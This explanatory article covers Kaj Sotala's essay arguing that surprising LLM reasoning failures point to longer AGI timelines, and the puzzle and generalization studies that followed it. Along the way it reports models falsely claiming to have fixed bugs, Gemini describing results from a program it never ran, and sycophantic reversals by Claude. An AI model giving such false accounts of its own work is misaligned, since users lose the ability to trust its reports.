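# Kaj Sotala's argument from surprising LLM reasoning failures against very short AGI timelines

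## The argument and what its evidence can show

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* is an essay by Kaj Sotala, a writer and former AI risk researcher. It was
published on 15 April 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where researchers and amateurs debate the future of AI. Sotala described simple tasks that the leading language models failed at the time. He argued from these failures that human-level AI probably needed discoveries nobody had yet made, and that the shortest forecasts of its arrival were therefore implausible.

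A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. Almost all LLMs use the transformer, a type of neural network. A reasoning model is an LLM that has learned to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Scaling means improving models with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), without a new kind of method. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the range of cognitive tasks people can, including unfamiliar ones, and a timeline is a forecast of when AGI or something comparable will arrive.

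In 2012, as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Sotala worked with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute on *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, an analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They argued on theoretical grounds that such predictions were likely to be poor, and found that the experts contradicted each other. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that last finding to a spreadsheet error, and both accepted the correction. Sotala later did research for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, and currently works as an emotion coach and newsletter writer.

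Four months before the essay, Sotala asked LessWrong readers in *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines* (2024) to defend forecasts of AGI in "five years or less". The defences Sotala had met so far were weak. People cited private reflection that they declined to explain, the opinions of staff at AI companies, or a feeling about the pace of progress. The view was also uncommon among researchers. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median forecast gave AGI a 50% chance within either 23 or 92 years, depending on the wording of the question. Of 138 researchers at a 2024 workshop, 16.6% chose five years or less and 37% chose twenty or more.

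One commenter replied with a model, using it to give even odds that AI would master a benchmark of research-engineering tasks by the end of 2025. The commenter listed what would still be missing, such as the ability to do longer tasks and to work in large codebases, and thought it quite plausible that AI would close those gaps by the end of 2028. A forecast like this assumes that steady work on existing methods will close the gaps, which Sotala disputes in his essay.

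### From simple failures to longer timelines

Models made illegal moves in a sliding puzzle and lost at tic-tac-toe in the same way again and again. They asked several questions after an instruction to ask one, announced bug fixes that fixed nothing, and gave a toddler in a story the inner life of an older child. Many of these tasks, Sotala thought, were within reach of a child in elementary school. The argument from there has six steps:

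1. Models fail at tasks that their other abilities would lead anyone to expect them to manage.
2. Nothing makes these tasks impossible for an LLM. A little training on each would fix it.
3. The models must already have trained on many similar tasks. If that training did not carry over, they are weak at generalization, which means applying what they learned in training to tasks that differ from the training examples.
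4. AGI must, by definition, deal with novelty.
5. Further scaling seems unlikely to cure the weakness, so AGI probably needs qualitative breakthroughs: new methods or capabilities that more scaling would not supply.
6. Most forecasts of five years or less assume that no such breakthrough is necessary, and so they are implausible.

Sotala has stated the conclusion in a stronger and a weaker form. In the text accompanying the podcast reading of the essay, Sotala calls the failures strong evidence that current approaches "won't get us AGI". The edited post adds "without some new breakthroughs". In the comments, Sotala wrote that transformers might well reach AGI, but expected that to take "at least a few breakthroughs more". Sotala added that one breakthrough might even be enough to fix the failures in the essay, with others needed for an AI that generalizes beyond code, games and mathematics.

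The edit makes the claim easier to defend but harder to test. A transformer that reached AGI would refute the podcast wording. It would refute the edited wording only if it got there without a breakthrough, and people disagree about what counts as one. Sotala allowed that the missing piece might be memory. A commenter who expected memory to matter a great deal thought it required no breakthrough, only integrating and improving techniques that developers already had. If a transformer reached AGI through better memory, both could conclude that they had been right.

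The argument depends mostly on the inference from surprising failures to weak generalization. The failures are surprising because a person with the abilities LLMs have would also have the abilities they lack. Thane Ruthenis, whose pessimistic forecast Sotala endorsed, made the same observation in *A Bear Case* (2025), writing that an LLM can do one task and fail at a nearly identical one, though any human who can do the first can also do the second.

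*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa et al., 2025) gives a formal account of when this kind of inference fails. For a concept such as the haiku, *X* is the set of all strings of text relevant to it, including definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that marks each string in *X* as valid or invalid, and *f\** is the correct interpretation. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. This set is limited because people misunderstand concepts in only so many ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku runs 5-8-5, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore pick a small "keystone" set of questions that a person with an interpretation in *F*ₕ will answer correctly in full only if that interpretation is *f\**. A short exam can therefore test a person's grasp of a whole concept.

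The guarantee also holds for LLMs if their set of possible interpretations, *F*ₗ, is the same as *F*ₕ. Otherwise, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a case a potemkin, after the fake villages.

This mismatch supports Sotala's view that a high score on a test built for humans is weaker evidence of general ability than it looks. But it also somewhat weakens the failures as evidence for his argument. An adult who cannot keep track of six pieces on a small board probably has wider problems. In an LLM, the same lapse may be isolated or may come with wider problems, and human experience is a poor guide to which.

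One commenter compared the failures to optical illusions, which are baffling from outside but don't indicate a general defect in vision. Sotala replied that the failures seemed to lie at the core of how LLMs reason, but conceded that he was relying on a strong intuition from long use and had no rigorous argument. Another commenter pointed out that human learners also transfer knowledge badly, and that students rarely apply what they know in a new domain without being explicitly prompted. Someone answered that this has more to do with schools than with brains. A commenter who had made a similar case to Sotala's in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* found his view plausible, but thought it very difficult to tell whether a method is unable to generalize or is unreliable but still improving.

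The idea that developers buy progress one skill at a time has better support. Beren Millidge, whom Dwarkesh Patel quotes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, attributed part of the rise in benchmark scores to billions of dollars spent on doctors, PhDs and other experts who write questions and worked answers that target specific capabilities. Millidge took this as a reason for slightly longer timelines. This doesn't settle how long timelines are, because the work of improving each skill might itself become automatic. One of Sotala's commenters imagined an AI that is good at finding the domains where it is weak and building training environments for them. Such a system could generalize poorly by Sotala's standard and still cover most of what people do.

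The same commenter doubted that an AI must be general to be dangerous, since it might be superhuman at persuasion and strategy while failing at basic reasoning elsewhere. Sotala could imagine such an AI but intuitively doubted that those skills would be enough for it to take over the world. He thought it might still "fail in a way that took humanity down with it". So even if the argument succeeds in showing that AGI is further away, serious harm from AI could still come sooner.

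### The "zero evidence" rule

Sotala expected AI companies to read the essay and fix the failures it describes. If a later model then passed all the tests, Sotala would consider that "zero evidence" that the model could reach AGI.

In probability theory, if one result of an ordinary test would raise someone's confidence in a claim, the other result has to lower it. Otherwise the person would know before the test which way their opinion was going to move. Sotala's argument appears to break this rule by counting failures as evidence but not successes.

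Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that AGI needs breakthroughs. They pick a simple task that no developer has trained for, and judge that current models would fail it with 90% probability if AGI does need breakthroughs and with 60% probability if it does not. The second figure is high because even a method on its way to AGI has plenty of rough edges. If the model fails, the probability that AGI needs breakthroughs becomes

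(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

If the model succeeds, it becomes

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%.

A success moves the estimate three times as far as a failure does, because success was less expected. Someone who updates on failures of this kind should therefore update more on a success.

If the task is published and a company trains on it, its model will pass, say, 95% of the time whether or not the company's methods lead to AGI. Because a pass is equally likely either way, it doesn't change the estimate. Cases where nobody outside the company knows what went into the training fall in between. The table works through all three, again with invented numbers and a starting estimate of 50%.

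| Task | Chance of success if AGI needs breakthroughs | Chance of success if it does not | Estimate after success | Estimate after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 10% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Published, 80% chance of training on it | 78% | 84% | 48% | 58% |
| Published, certain training on it | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

Sotala's rule is therefore close to right for published tasks. Someone moved to 60% by the original failures should stay at about 60% when a later model passes the same tests. The update should be exactly zero only if we are certain the model was trained on them, but the difference here is only two percentage points.

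However, the rule depends on the companies having had time to act. OpenAI released a reasoning model called o4-mini the day after the essay appeared, too soon to have trained it on the essay. A commenter reported that the model's "high" setting solved the sliding puzzle that same day. The training data may have included other sliding puzzles, and the commenter suspected that the model had written a search program to find the answer, so the result is only weak evidence that the model can solve novel problems. Sotala still accepted it as a success.

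The rule fails completely for fresh tasks, and Sotala did not really claim otherwise. A commenter recalled the many critics who had named something LLMs could not do, only for the next models to do it. Sotala replied that those critics had predicted failure at a particular task. He instead expected models to learn all the tasks in the essay and still show "puzzling deficiencies" in other important tasks that nobody had explicitly trained them to do. A run of new models that handled one unfamiliar task after another would count heavily against this prediction.

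Unfamiliar tasks are hard to find because the models have been trained on a large share of everything people have written. The same commenter knew of no principled way to decide what falls outside that training, so they proposed generating the problems at random. They were building a test in which a model must experiment to work out the rules of a randomly constructed system that could not have been in its training data.

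### Failures without a count

Sotala also doesn't specify which tasks count or how many failures would confirm his prediction. This matters because anyone who looks hard enough for a failure will find one.

If a user tries five fresh tasks under the invented odds above, and the results are independent, the model will fail at least one 99.999% of the time if AGI needs breakthroughs and 99% of the time if it does not. A report that says only "I found a task it fails" should therefore barely change a 50% estimate that AGI needs breakthroughs. If the user instead reports that the model failed all five tasks, the estimate should rise to 88%, even if the failures are the same ones, because readers now know how many tasks the user tried.

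Sotala gave no such count. Many of the examples came up in ordinary work, coaching experiments and fiction written with Claude, which counts in the essay's favor because Sotala did not design those tasks to trip up a model. Sotala also mentioned contrary results, including that GPT-4.5 seemed to obey the one-question instruction in a brief trial and that newer models made fewer of these mistakes than older ones. But ordinary work with an LLM also produces a great many unremarkable successes that nobody writes down. Another commenter noted that models' mistakes have become more alike as the models have improved, so five models failing the same puzzle is closer to one observation than to five.

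A single clear, detailed example is still enough to show that the output of a model with impressive benchmark scores can contain an illegal move alongside a statement that the answer has been double-checked. It cannot show how often this happens or whether it is becoming rarer, and a timeline depends on both.

Other people's private tests, which Sotala quoted, have a similar problem. One person had a single easy test that no model had yet passed. Another reported that GPT-4.5 failed theirs, just as its predecessors had. Keeping a test private keeps it out of training data, but people tend to keep the tests that models still fail and stop mentioning the ones that models pass. The best of the private tests was a set of ten logic puzzles that someone had settled on about two years earlier, resolving to take it seriously if LLMs ever solved them. DeepSeek solved two and o3-mini-high, an OpenAI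 reasoning model, solved three. These scores are out of a fixed total, but there is no human score to compare them with. The puzzles' author believed that most smart LessWrong readers would get all ten with enough time, but had never checked.

Mancoridis and colleagues counted failures on a larger scale. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed on 40% of requests to produce an example and 40% of requests to edit one. When judging whether a given example fitted the concept, they got a little over a quarter of the answers wrong, an error score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the group, did no better than the rest at producing examples and worse than most at editing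 them.

These are rates over a stated set of questions, so the objection about selective reporting does not apply to them, and they support Sotala's impression that models often know a thing and fail to apply it. They do not show that fixing this failure requires a breakthrough. Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people make errors on the same tasks, and relied instead on examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. They also put their questions and annotations online, where developers can train on them. A later model might therefore score better because it was trained on this material, and the same doubt applies to a pass on Sotala's published tasks.

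## Puzzles and games

The first failure in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* is a sliding puzzle. Six named pieces share a board of nine squares, and a piece can move up, down, left or right into an adjacent empty square. Sotala asked several models for the smallest number of moves from the first position to the second:

```
Start                        Target
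Sun     Leaf      –          Snake   Star    Flower
Bell    Snake     Star       –       Sun     –
–       Flower    –          Leaf    –       Bell
```

One reader worked it out by hand and posted a 15-move solution in the comments:

| Moves | What happens | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Bell down; Snake left | Sun, Leaf, – | Snake, –, Star | Bell, Flower, – |
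| 3–5 | Flower right; Star up; Flower up | Sun, Leaf, Star | Snake, –, Flower | Bell, –, – |
| 6–7 | Bell right twice | Sun, Leaf, Star | Snake, –, Flower | –, –, Bell |
| 8–10 | Leaf down twice, then left | Sun, –, Star | Snake, –, Flower | Leaf, –, Bell |
| 11–12 | Sun right, then down | –, –, Star | Snake, Sun, Flower | Leaf, –, Bell |
| 13–15 | Star left; Flower up; Snake up | Snake, Star, Flower | –, Sun, – | Leaf, –, Bell |

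No shorter solution exists. Sun starts two horizontal or vertical steps from its target square, Leaf three, Bell three, Snake two, Star two and Flower three, for a total of 15. A legal move shifts one piece by one step, so it lowers the total by at most one, and any solution needs at least 15 moves.

Every legal solution also has an odd number of moves. If the rows and columns are numbered from 1 to 3, the row and column numbers of all six pieces add up to 22 at the start and 23 at the target. Each legal move changes this sum by exactly one, so getting from 22 to 23 takes an odd number of moves. GPT-4.5 answered 30, so its solution must contain an illegal move or a miscount. An illegal move is more likely, because Sotala caught the model moving a piece diagonally. A diagonal move changes the sum by zero or two, so a solution with an odd number of diagonal moves could have an even number of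 moves in total.

DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Grok 3 also made diagonal moves. All four models acknowledged the error once Sotala pointed it out, but Grok 3 did not then attempt a new solution.

Claude 3.7, in its reasoning mode, failed more strangely. At move 7 it moved Snake left into a square that Flower occupied, but listed the destination as the square Snake was already in. Snake was missing from the next diagram, and when it reappeared, Star was missing. When Sotala asked about move 7, Claude changed the wording but kept the illegal move.

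However, Claude solved the puzzle when Sotala first asked it how to solve such puzzles in general. It named a suitable algorithm and, when given the same two positions in the next message, wrote and ran a program that found a 15-move solution. Sotala considers it a common pattern that a model can describe the right method when asked but does not use it unprompted.

### Programs, and a person working in text

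Readers soon got the right answer from other models. Both o1 and o3 wrote a breadth-first search, a program that lists every position reachable in one move, then every new position reachable in two, and so on until it finds the target. Six pieces can occupy nine squares in 60,480 ways, so the search takes a computer very little time. o4-mini-high probably found its answer the same way, but did not come up with the distance argument when a commenter asked for a proof.

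Gemini 2.5 Pro described the same search correctly but did not run it, and reported that running it had given 23 moves. Its account of the supposed run was wrong at the first step, where it listed five positions reachable in one move instead of six. The odd-number test does not rule out this answer, because moving a piece back and forth four times extends a 15-move solution to 23.

The reader who posted the 15-move solution found it while pretending to be an LLM, writing only text, without pictures or copy and paste. They tried to move Star into Leaf's square, forgot a move they had just made, drew the board wrongly and at one point confused the current position with the target. Another commenter objected that the reader still had an advantage, because they saw the rows laid out on a screen, while an LLM receives them as a single sequence.

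So humans also make slips like these, and this person made many. But the person noticed each one, went back to an earlier position and finished 80% confident in a correct answer. Claude, by contrast, failed to correct an illegal move even after Sotala pointed to the exact step. Sotala agreed that someone who is bad at math would struggle to find the shortest solution, but thought anyone could recognize an invalid move once they were looking at it.

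### Tic-tac-toe and chess

A LessWrong user whom Sotala quotes beat o1 at tic-tac-toe repeatedly in one chat, using the same strategy each time. The strategy relied on a fork, a move that creates two threats at once, so the opponent can block only one. For example, if X holds two opposite corners and O holds the center, O loses by taking a third corner, because X has to block by taking the fourth, which gives X two open lines. O can avoid this by taking a side square.

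The user encouraged o1 to try something new, but some of its new moves were equivalent to old ones by symmetry. In the last game, o1 was one move from winning when the user set up another fork, and o1 conceded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as badly.

In August 2025 a commenter reported that GPT-5 still lost in the usual way, but that GPT-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length, blocked the first fork. The commenter then tried a second fork instead of playing for a draw, and lost.

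Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, give the counts that these anecdotes lack. They had each model play 100 games against a program that never makes a mistake, so a draw was the best possible result. Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100, GPT-5.4 lost 4, GLM-5.2 lost 9, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano lost 22.

The same three leading models each played ten games of Connect Four against a search program and lost every one. They lasted about ten moves of their own on average, whereas perfect play by both sides takes at least twenty moves each. Rada and Lisý think a casual player can master Connect Four, but they report no games between people and this program, so it is hard to know how bad the result is.

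Newer models were not always better in the early anecdotes. A commenter played chess against three OpenAI models. o4-mini-high allowed checkmate within six moves and insisted that it had no better option, while o3 lasted 16 moves. The older GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, played 24 pretty good moves before it lost track of the pieces. These were single games, but they suggest that training a model to reason does not improve every skill.

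### Generalization, tracking or spatial experience

Sotala saw two problems in how models attempted the sliding puzzle. They shuffled pieces around instead of first choosing a method, and their spatial reasoning broke down when pieces vanished. A commenter who studies LLM generality considered the second a reliability problem, arguing that LLMs handle context and vagueness very well but struggle to keep an exact record of something like a game board. The commenter added that ordinary computer storage could keep that record for them, and that the models' own tracking had been improving from model to model.

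Someone else suspected that the puzzle is easy for people only because they have experience with physical objects. People have spent thousands of hours in a world where two things cannot occupy the same place, while an LLM's training data contains relatively few boards drawn in text. On this view, any test on a grid partly measures spatial experience, and a fairer test of general reasoning would not involve space.

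Rada and Lisý ran something close to that test. In one version of their game, players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the winner is the first to hold three that add up to 30. The numbers can be arranged in a 3×3 square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 30, so the game is tic-tac-toe without a board. Of six smaller models, three played slightly better than in ordinary tic-tac-toe, one did equally well and two did worse. GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves fell from 88% to 79%, and GPT-OSS's fell from 90% to 78%.

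All six models should have done much worse if they had only memorized positions on the usual grid, and removing the board should have helped more if their main weakness were spatial. Neither explanation can be confidently ruled out, because the models often recognized the game and could have translated it back to the grid. The clearest case of apparent transfer is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries and still chose an optimal move 99% of the time. This is some evidence that skill can transfer to an unfamiliar form of a task, though tic-tac-toe itself is a very familiar game.

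### Apple's puzzle study and its critics

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a controlled test of similar abilities. They used four puzzles of adjustable size, analyzed 25 answers per model at each size, and checked every move with a simulator. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

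Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini could solve small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt barely helped in the two puzzles where the researchers tried it. Size alone did not predict failure, since Claude 3.7 almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suggested that the models had probably seen few of the larger river crossings in training, which fits Sotala's view that LLMs do best close to their training data.

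In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the study's design. River crossings with six or more pairs of people were impossible, because the boat held only three. For the largest towers, a full list of moves could exceed the output limit, and models sometimes cut the list short with a remark about its length. Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves. Several models then solved the 15-disk tower, which takes 32,767 moves, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials.

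In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues restricted the river crossings to fewer than six pairs and removed the largest towers, but maintained that their main result still held. On the eight-disk tower, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models reached any length limit. Most models failed even at river crossings with three pairs, which are solvable.

A replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro supports both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) requested only a few moves at a time, so that output length no longer mattered, and the model still stumbled at around eight disks. But it solved river crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These take nearly 200 trips, but one pair can simply stay with the boat and ferry the others over, one pair at a time. The model had far more trouble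 with five pairs and a boat for three, where it had to search for one of the few sequences of trips that work instead of repeating a routine.

The sudden drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a small, steady error rate can produce a collapse. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, report similar drops across nine puzzles, with models that include GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that genuine reasoning should decline gradually as puzzles grow, and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But they also give a formula in which a model that gets each move right with probability *p* completes *L* moves without error with probability *p*ᴸ. With one error per 200 moves, it would solve the five-disk tower 86% of the time, seven disks 53%,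 eight disks 28%, nine disks 8% and ten disks 0.6%.

However, a steady error rate does not fully explain Apple's results. A first error around move 40 suggests roughly one error per 40 moves. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk tower less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 solved it almost every time. The error rate per move apparently rose as the puzzle grew, which is harder to attribute to chance errors accumulating over a long list of moves.

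Utsho and colleagues also found that gains on one type of puzzle did not carry over to others. This finding is more directly relevant to Sotala's argument than the collapse is.

### Whether code counts

Sotala accepted o4-mini-high's answer whether or not it used a program, because "anything that gives the right result counts as a success". Shojaee and colleagues disagree. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a math exam, when the teacher already has the answers and wants to know what the student understands. They also doubt that a model that cannot reliably carry out steps by itself could be trusted to write complex code.

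Sotala's own example counts against that last point. Claude 3.7 could not keep track of six pieces when working through the puzzle by hand, but it wrote a working search program for the same puzzle.

Sotala's standard makes sense for forecasting what AI will be able to do, because future systems will have computers to use. But breadth-first search is a textbook method, so a model's ability to write one is weak evidence of how it would handle a problem with no textbook method. Gemini's answer of 23 fails by either standard and is perhaps more worrying than an illegal move, because Gemini gave it as the result of a program it had never run.

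### Sliding puzzles since 2025

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested how well four models plan without code, using 50 sliding-tile puzzles on a 3×3 board with eight tiles and one empty square. With the most helpful prompt, GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% on the first attempt, and 68% after feedback and up to three more attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle on the first attempt under one prompt and none under the other two.

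Schepanowski and Ling then tried to separate planning from board tracking. A program kept the board up to date and listed the legal moves, and the model only had to choose one. No model solved any of the puzzles, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run. They conclude that the models plan poorly even when they don't have to track the board. But this setup also made the model choose each move in a new request that contained only the current board and the previous move. A model that made a good plan at one step had no record of it at the next, so the setup may have caused some of the looping.

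By October 2026 the best models no longer made these mistakes. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) asked models for the shortest solution to larger 4×4 boards, some with blocked squares, in a single response without tools. The main test had 320 boards with shortest solutions of 10 to 40 moves, and each model tried every board three times.

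| Model | Reached the target | Used the fewest moves | Made an illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 3.4% |

Even the weaker models rarely make illegal moves, the most striking part of Sotala's example. Finding the shortest route is still difficult. On the 40-move boards, the shortest possible solution was on average 63% as long as Astra's. On a separate set of boards that need 50 or 60 moves, Astra still reached the target every time but took an average of 71 more moves than necessary.

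Cheng and Ling prove the shortest solution length with the same distance argument that settles Sotala's puzzle. This limits them to boards that a solver can finish without moving a tile away from its target. They did not test boards that require such detours, which might be harder.

The commenter who blamed unreliable tracking would expect this improvement. Sotala also predicted in the comments that reasoning models would learn to solve such puzzles reliably, because developers can generate and check them automatically, but would "not necessarily get much better at anything else". Under his "zero evidence" rule, success on a type of puzzle he had published would not count against his argument anyway.

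## Instructions, code repair and fiction

The sliding puzzle has a provably shortest solution. Most of the other failures in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* come from coaching, programming and fiction, where many answers are acceptable but a reader can still recognize a bad one.

### Coaching and code

Sotala wrote a prompt telling a model to coach its user, with rules that included asking exactly one question at a time and keeping every response to one paragraph. Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7 kept breaking both rules, and so did 3.7 in its reasoning mode. Every version of GPT up to GPT-4o also asked several questions at once. A blunter prompt telling the model to stop writing once its answer contained a question mark did not work reliably either.

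Claude Sonnet 3.6 repeatedly claimed to have fixed bugs in short Python scripts it had written, when the bugs were still there. In one case Sotala gave up on the model and found the bug himself in ten minutes.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had a similar experience with o1. According to an error message, a function called ChatCompletion was deprecated, meaning that programmers should no longer use it. o1 twice returned code that still contained the function, along with a statement that the code avoided it. When Goertzel persisted, o1 replaced it with a function that does not exist. Goertzel suspected that o1's training data did not cover a change OpenAI had made to its software in late 2023. That would explain why o1 didn't supply the right replacement, but not why it twice claimed to have avoided a function that a simple text search would have found in its code.

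### Stories written with Claude

Sotala asked Claude how a child of two or three thinks and behaves, then had it write a character of that age. The character came out too reflective. In a new chat, Claude estimated from the same writing that the child was between four and seven, depending on the scene. It also easily rewrote the child's thoughts to suit the intended age. Claude evidently had enough information about toddlers to judge and revise the text, but did not use it in the first draft.

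Another story was set on a planet where most people were hundreds or thousands of years old. Sotala introduced a character aged between 14 and the early twenties, depending on the version, and Claude repeatedly gave this character "decades" or "centuries" of experience. In one conversation, Claude made this mistake only about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) after the character's age was mentioned. In a third story, a woman left an item in her jacket pocket and the jacket in a closet, but later in the scene she touched the item in her pocket.

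In a weaker example, two agents of a fictional federal agency had to investigate a haunted hospital, and Claude suggested that they pose as health and safety inspectors. Sotala objected that the agents had law enforcement powers and could just use those. A commenter replied that real officers do sometimes pose as staff of other agencies, as when US immigration officers present themselves as local police, but did not think this damaged the main argument. A disguise also makes sense in the story. Sotala's prompt said that many of the hospital's staff were possessed or under the influence of people who were, which gave the agents a reason not to announce themselves. Claude dropped the idea as soon as Sotala questioned it, which may have been a bigger mistake than suggesting it.

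### Sycophancy

Sotala considers this readiness to agree with the user, called sycophancy, a reasoning failure in itself. Claude might call a character's behavior realistic or unrealistic depending on which answer the user's wording suggested. This happens partly because developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Sotala also suspects that a model with a poor grasp of a subject can explain any outcome equally well, so it has only the user's wishes to base its answer on. He adds that Claude is more likely to be sycophantic about a math problem it cannot solve than about one it can.

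That pattern fits his explanation, but it also fits sensible deference, since someone who doesn't know the answer has good reason to give weight to what the questioner seems to believe. Opposite judgments of the same character are better evidence of a reasoning failure, because the model has the text and can assess the character from it without relying on the questioner.

### Templates

To explain most of these failures, Sotala borrows an idea from Thane Ruthenis, who thinks that LLMs work from "templates", or stored problem patterns:

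1. The model retrieves the template closest to the prompt.
2. It fills in some details from the prompt.
3. It solves the resulting problem, which may not be the one the user posed.

A person may also start from a template, but then builds a model of the specific problem and adjusts it until it fits. In Ruthenis's analogy, the person colors in an irregular outline with a pencil, while an LLM has to cover the same area with ready-made paper shapes. A bigger collection of shapes gives a closer fit, so larger models improve, but complicated outlines require enormous collections.

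In the coaching example, the closest template is an ordinary coaching conversation, in which the coach asks several questions per turn. The model fills in the client's situation and also asks several questions, because the template doesn't include the one-question rule. Someone working from the actual request would treat that rule as part of the problem.

When Claude writes a toddler's thoughts, the closest template is a character's inner narration, and most such narration in the training data comes from older characters. Claude therefore describes a small child's circumstances but gives the child an older person's way of thinking. A request to make an existing passage suit a child's age evokes a different template, which would explain why the revision went well.

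Sotala recognizes the same initial error in his own thinking. During a power cut, he once thought he might as well play a video game, then realized that he couldn't without electricity. He believes LLMs often fail to correct themselves in this way.

The template account is hard to test because it can explain almost any result. If Claude writes a convincing toddler, the account says that a suitable template was close by, and if Claude fails, it says that none was. A test would require an independent way to tell which templates a model has. Pattern matching may also achieve more than the word "template" suggests. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the content words in texts with random nonsense, and LLMs could still recover much of the meaning. One model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair".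 The nonsense words match nothing the models have stored, so the models must have relied on more abstract patterns.

### Memorizing and reasoning at once

Sotala also cites Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, though he relied only on the abstract. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights". B must be lying, so A is the knight. If B instead says "At least one of us is a knave", then B is the knight and A is the knave. A model that has memorized the first puzzle will get the second one wrong.

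Xie and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, on up to 1,000 such puzzles of each size. Their memorization score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not after a small change. The score reached about 50% on training puzzles with eight people. The models solved almost no puzzles that stated that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. This looks a lot like Sotala's example of the young character with centuries of experience, since in both cases a familiar association overrode an explicit statement.

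However, training on puzzles of one size also usually improved the models' accuracy on other sizes, even when the training data contained only questions and answers without any reasoning. Memorization and generalization increased together. For example, suppose a model at first solves 40 puzzles out of 100, and still solves 20 of those after a small change to each. Later it solves 90, and still solves 55 of those after the change. Its memorization score has risen from 20% to 35%, while the fraction of its solved puzzles that it fails after the change has fallen from 50% to 39%.

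This is a problem for Ruthenis's description, in *A Bear Case*, of LLM competence as scattered points in the space of problems, plus their immediate surroundings. Those surroundings can evidently be fairly large, and they can grow with training. OpenAI's o1 was an early sign of how much difference a reasoning model could make. With no special training by the researchers, it solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles, while no other model without such training solved more than 11%.

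### How well people transfer what they learn

Some of Sotala's commenters doubted that people do much better, and research on schooling supports them. *Low Transfer of Learning*, an essay on education, describes over a century of research into whether lessons in one subject improve thinking elsewhere, and calls the results "decidedly negative". One reply is that teaching is more to blame than brains, which also has some support. *Questioning "General" Education* quotes an experiment by Jennifer Kaminski and colleagues in which learners who first met a concept in a generic form could apply it to a new problem with the same structure, while those who first met it in a concrete example did not do so spontaneously.

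A Stanford team including the psychologist James McClelland taught people and LLMs the same new material and compared how well they generalized from it. People generalized well. LLMs that learned the material through fine-tuning, or further training, mostly did not, and their prior expectations influenced them more, as the template account would predict. But when the material was in the prompt, LLMs could match the people who had not worked out an efficient way to represent it. How well an LLM generalizes therefore depends heavily on how it receives the information.

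Seth Herd, who has written about memory systems for LLMs, took the comparison with people further. He argued that people generalize only rarely, when they think carefully, and then remember the conclusion. He thought an AI agent could do the same with trained reasoning, tools and a memory outside the model, all of which developers already had in some form. Herd admitted that ChatGPT's new memory of past chats did not yet work very well. Another commenter had switched memory off when coding because they feared that a misunderstanding in one chat would spread to the next.

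The young character's age was in the same conversation, where Claude could have consulted it, so memory alone would not have fixed Sotala's stories. If Herd is right, the improvement has to come mainly from training models to look back and check.

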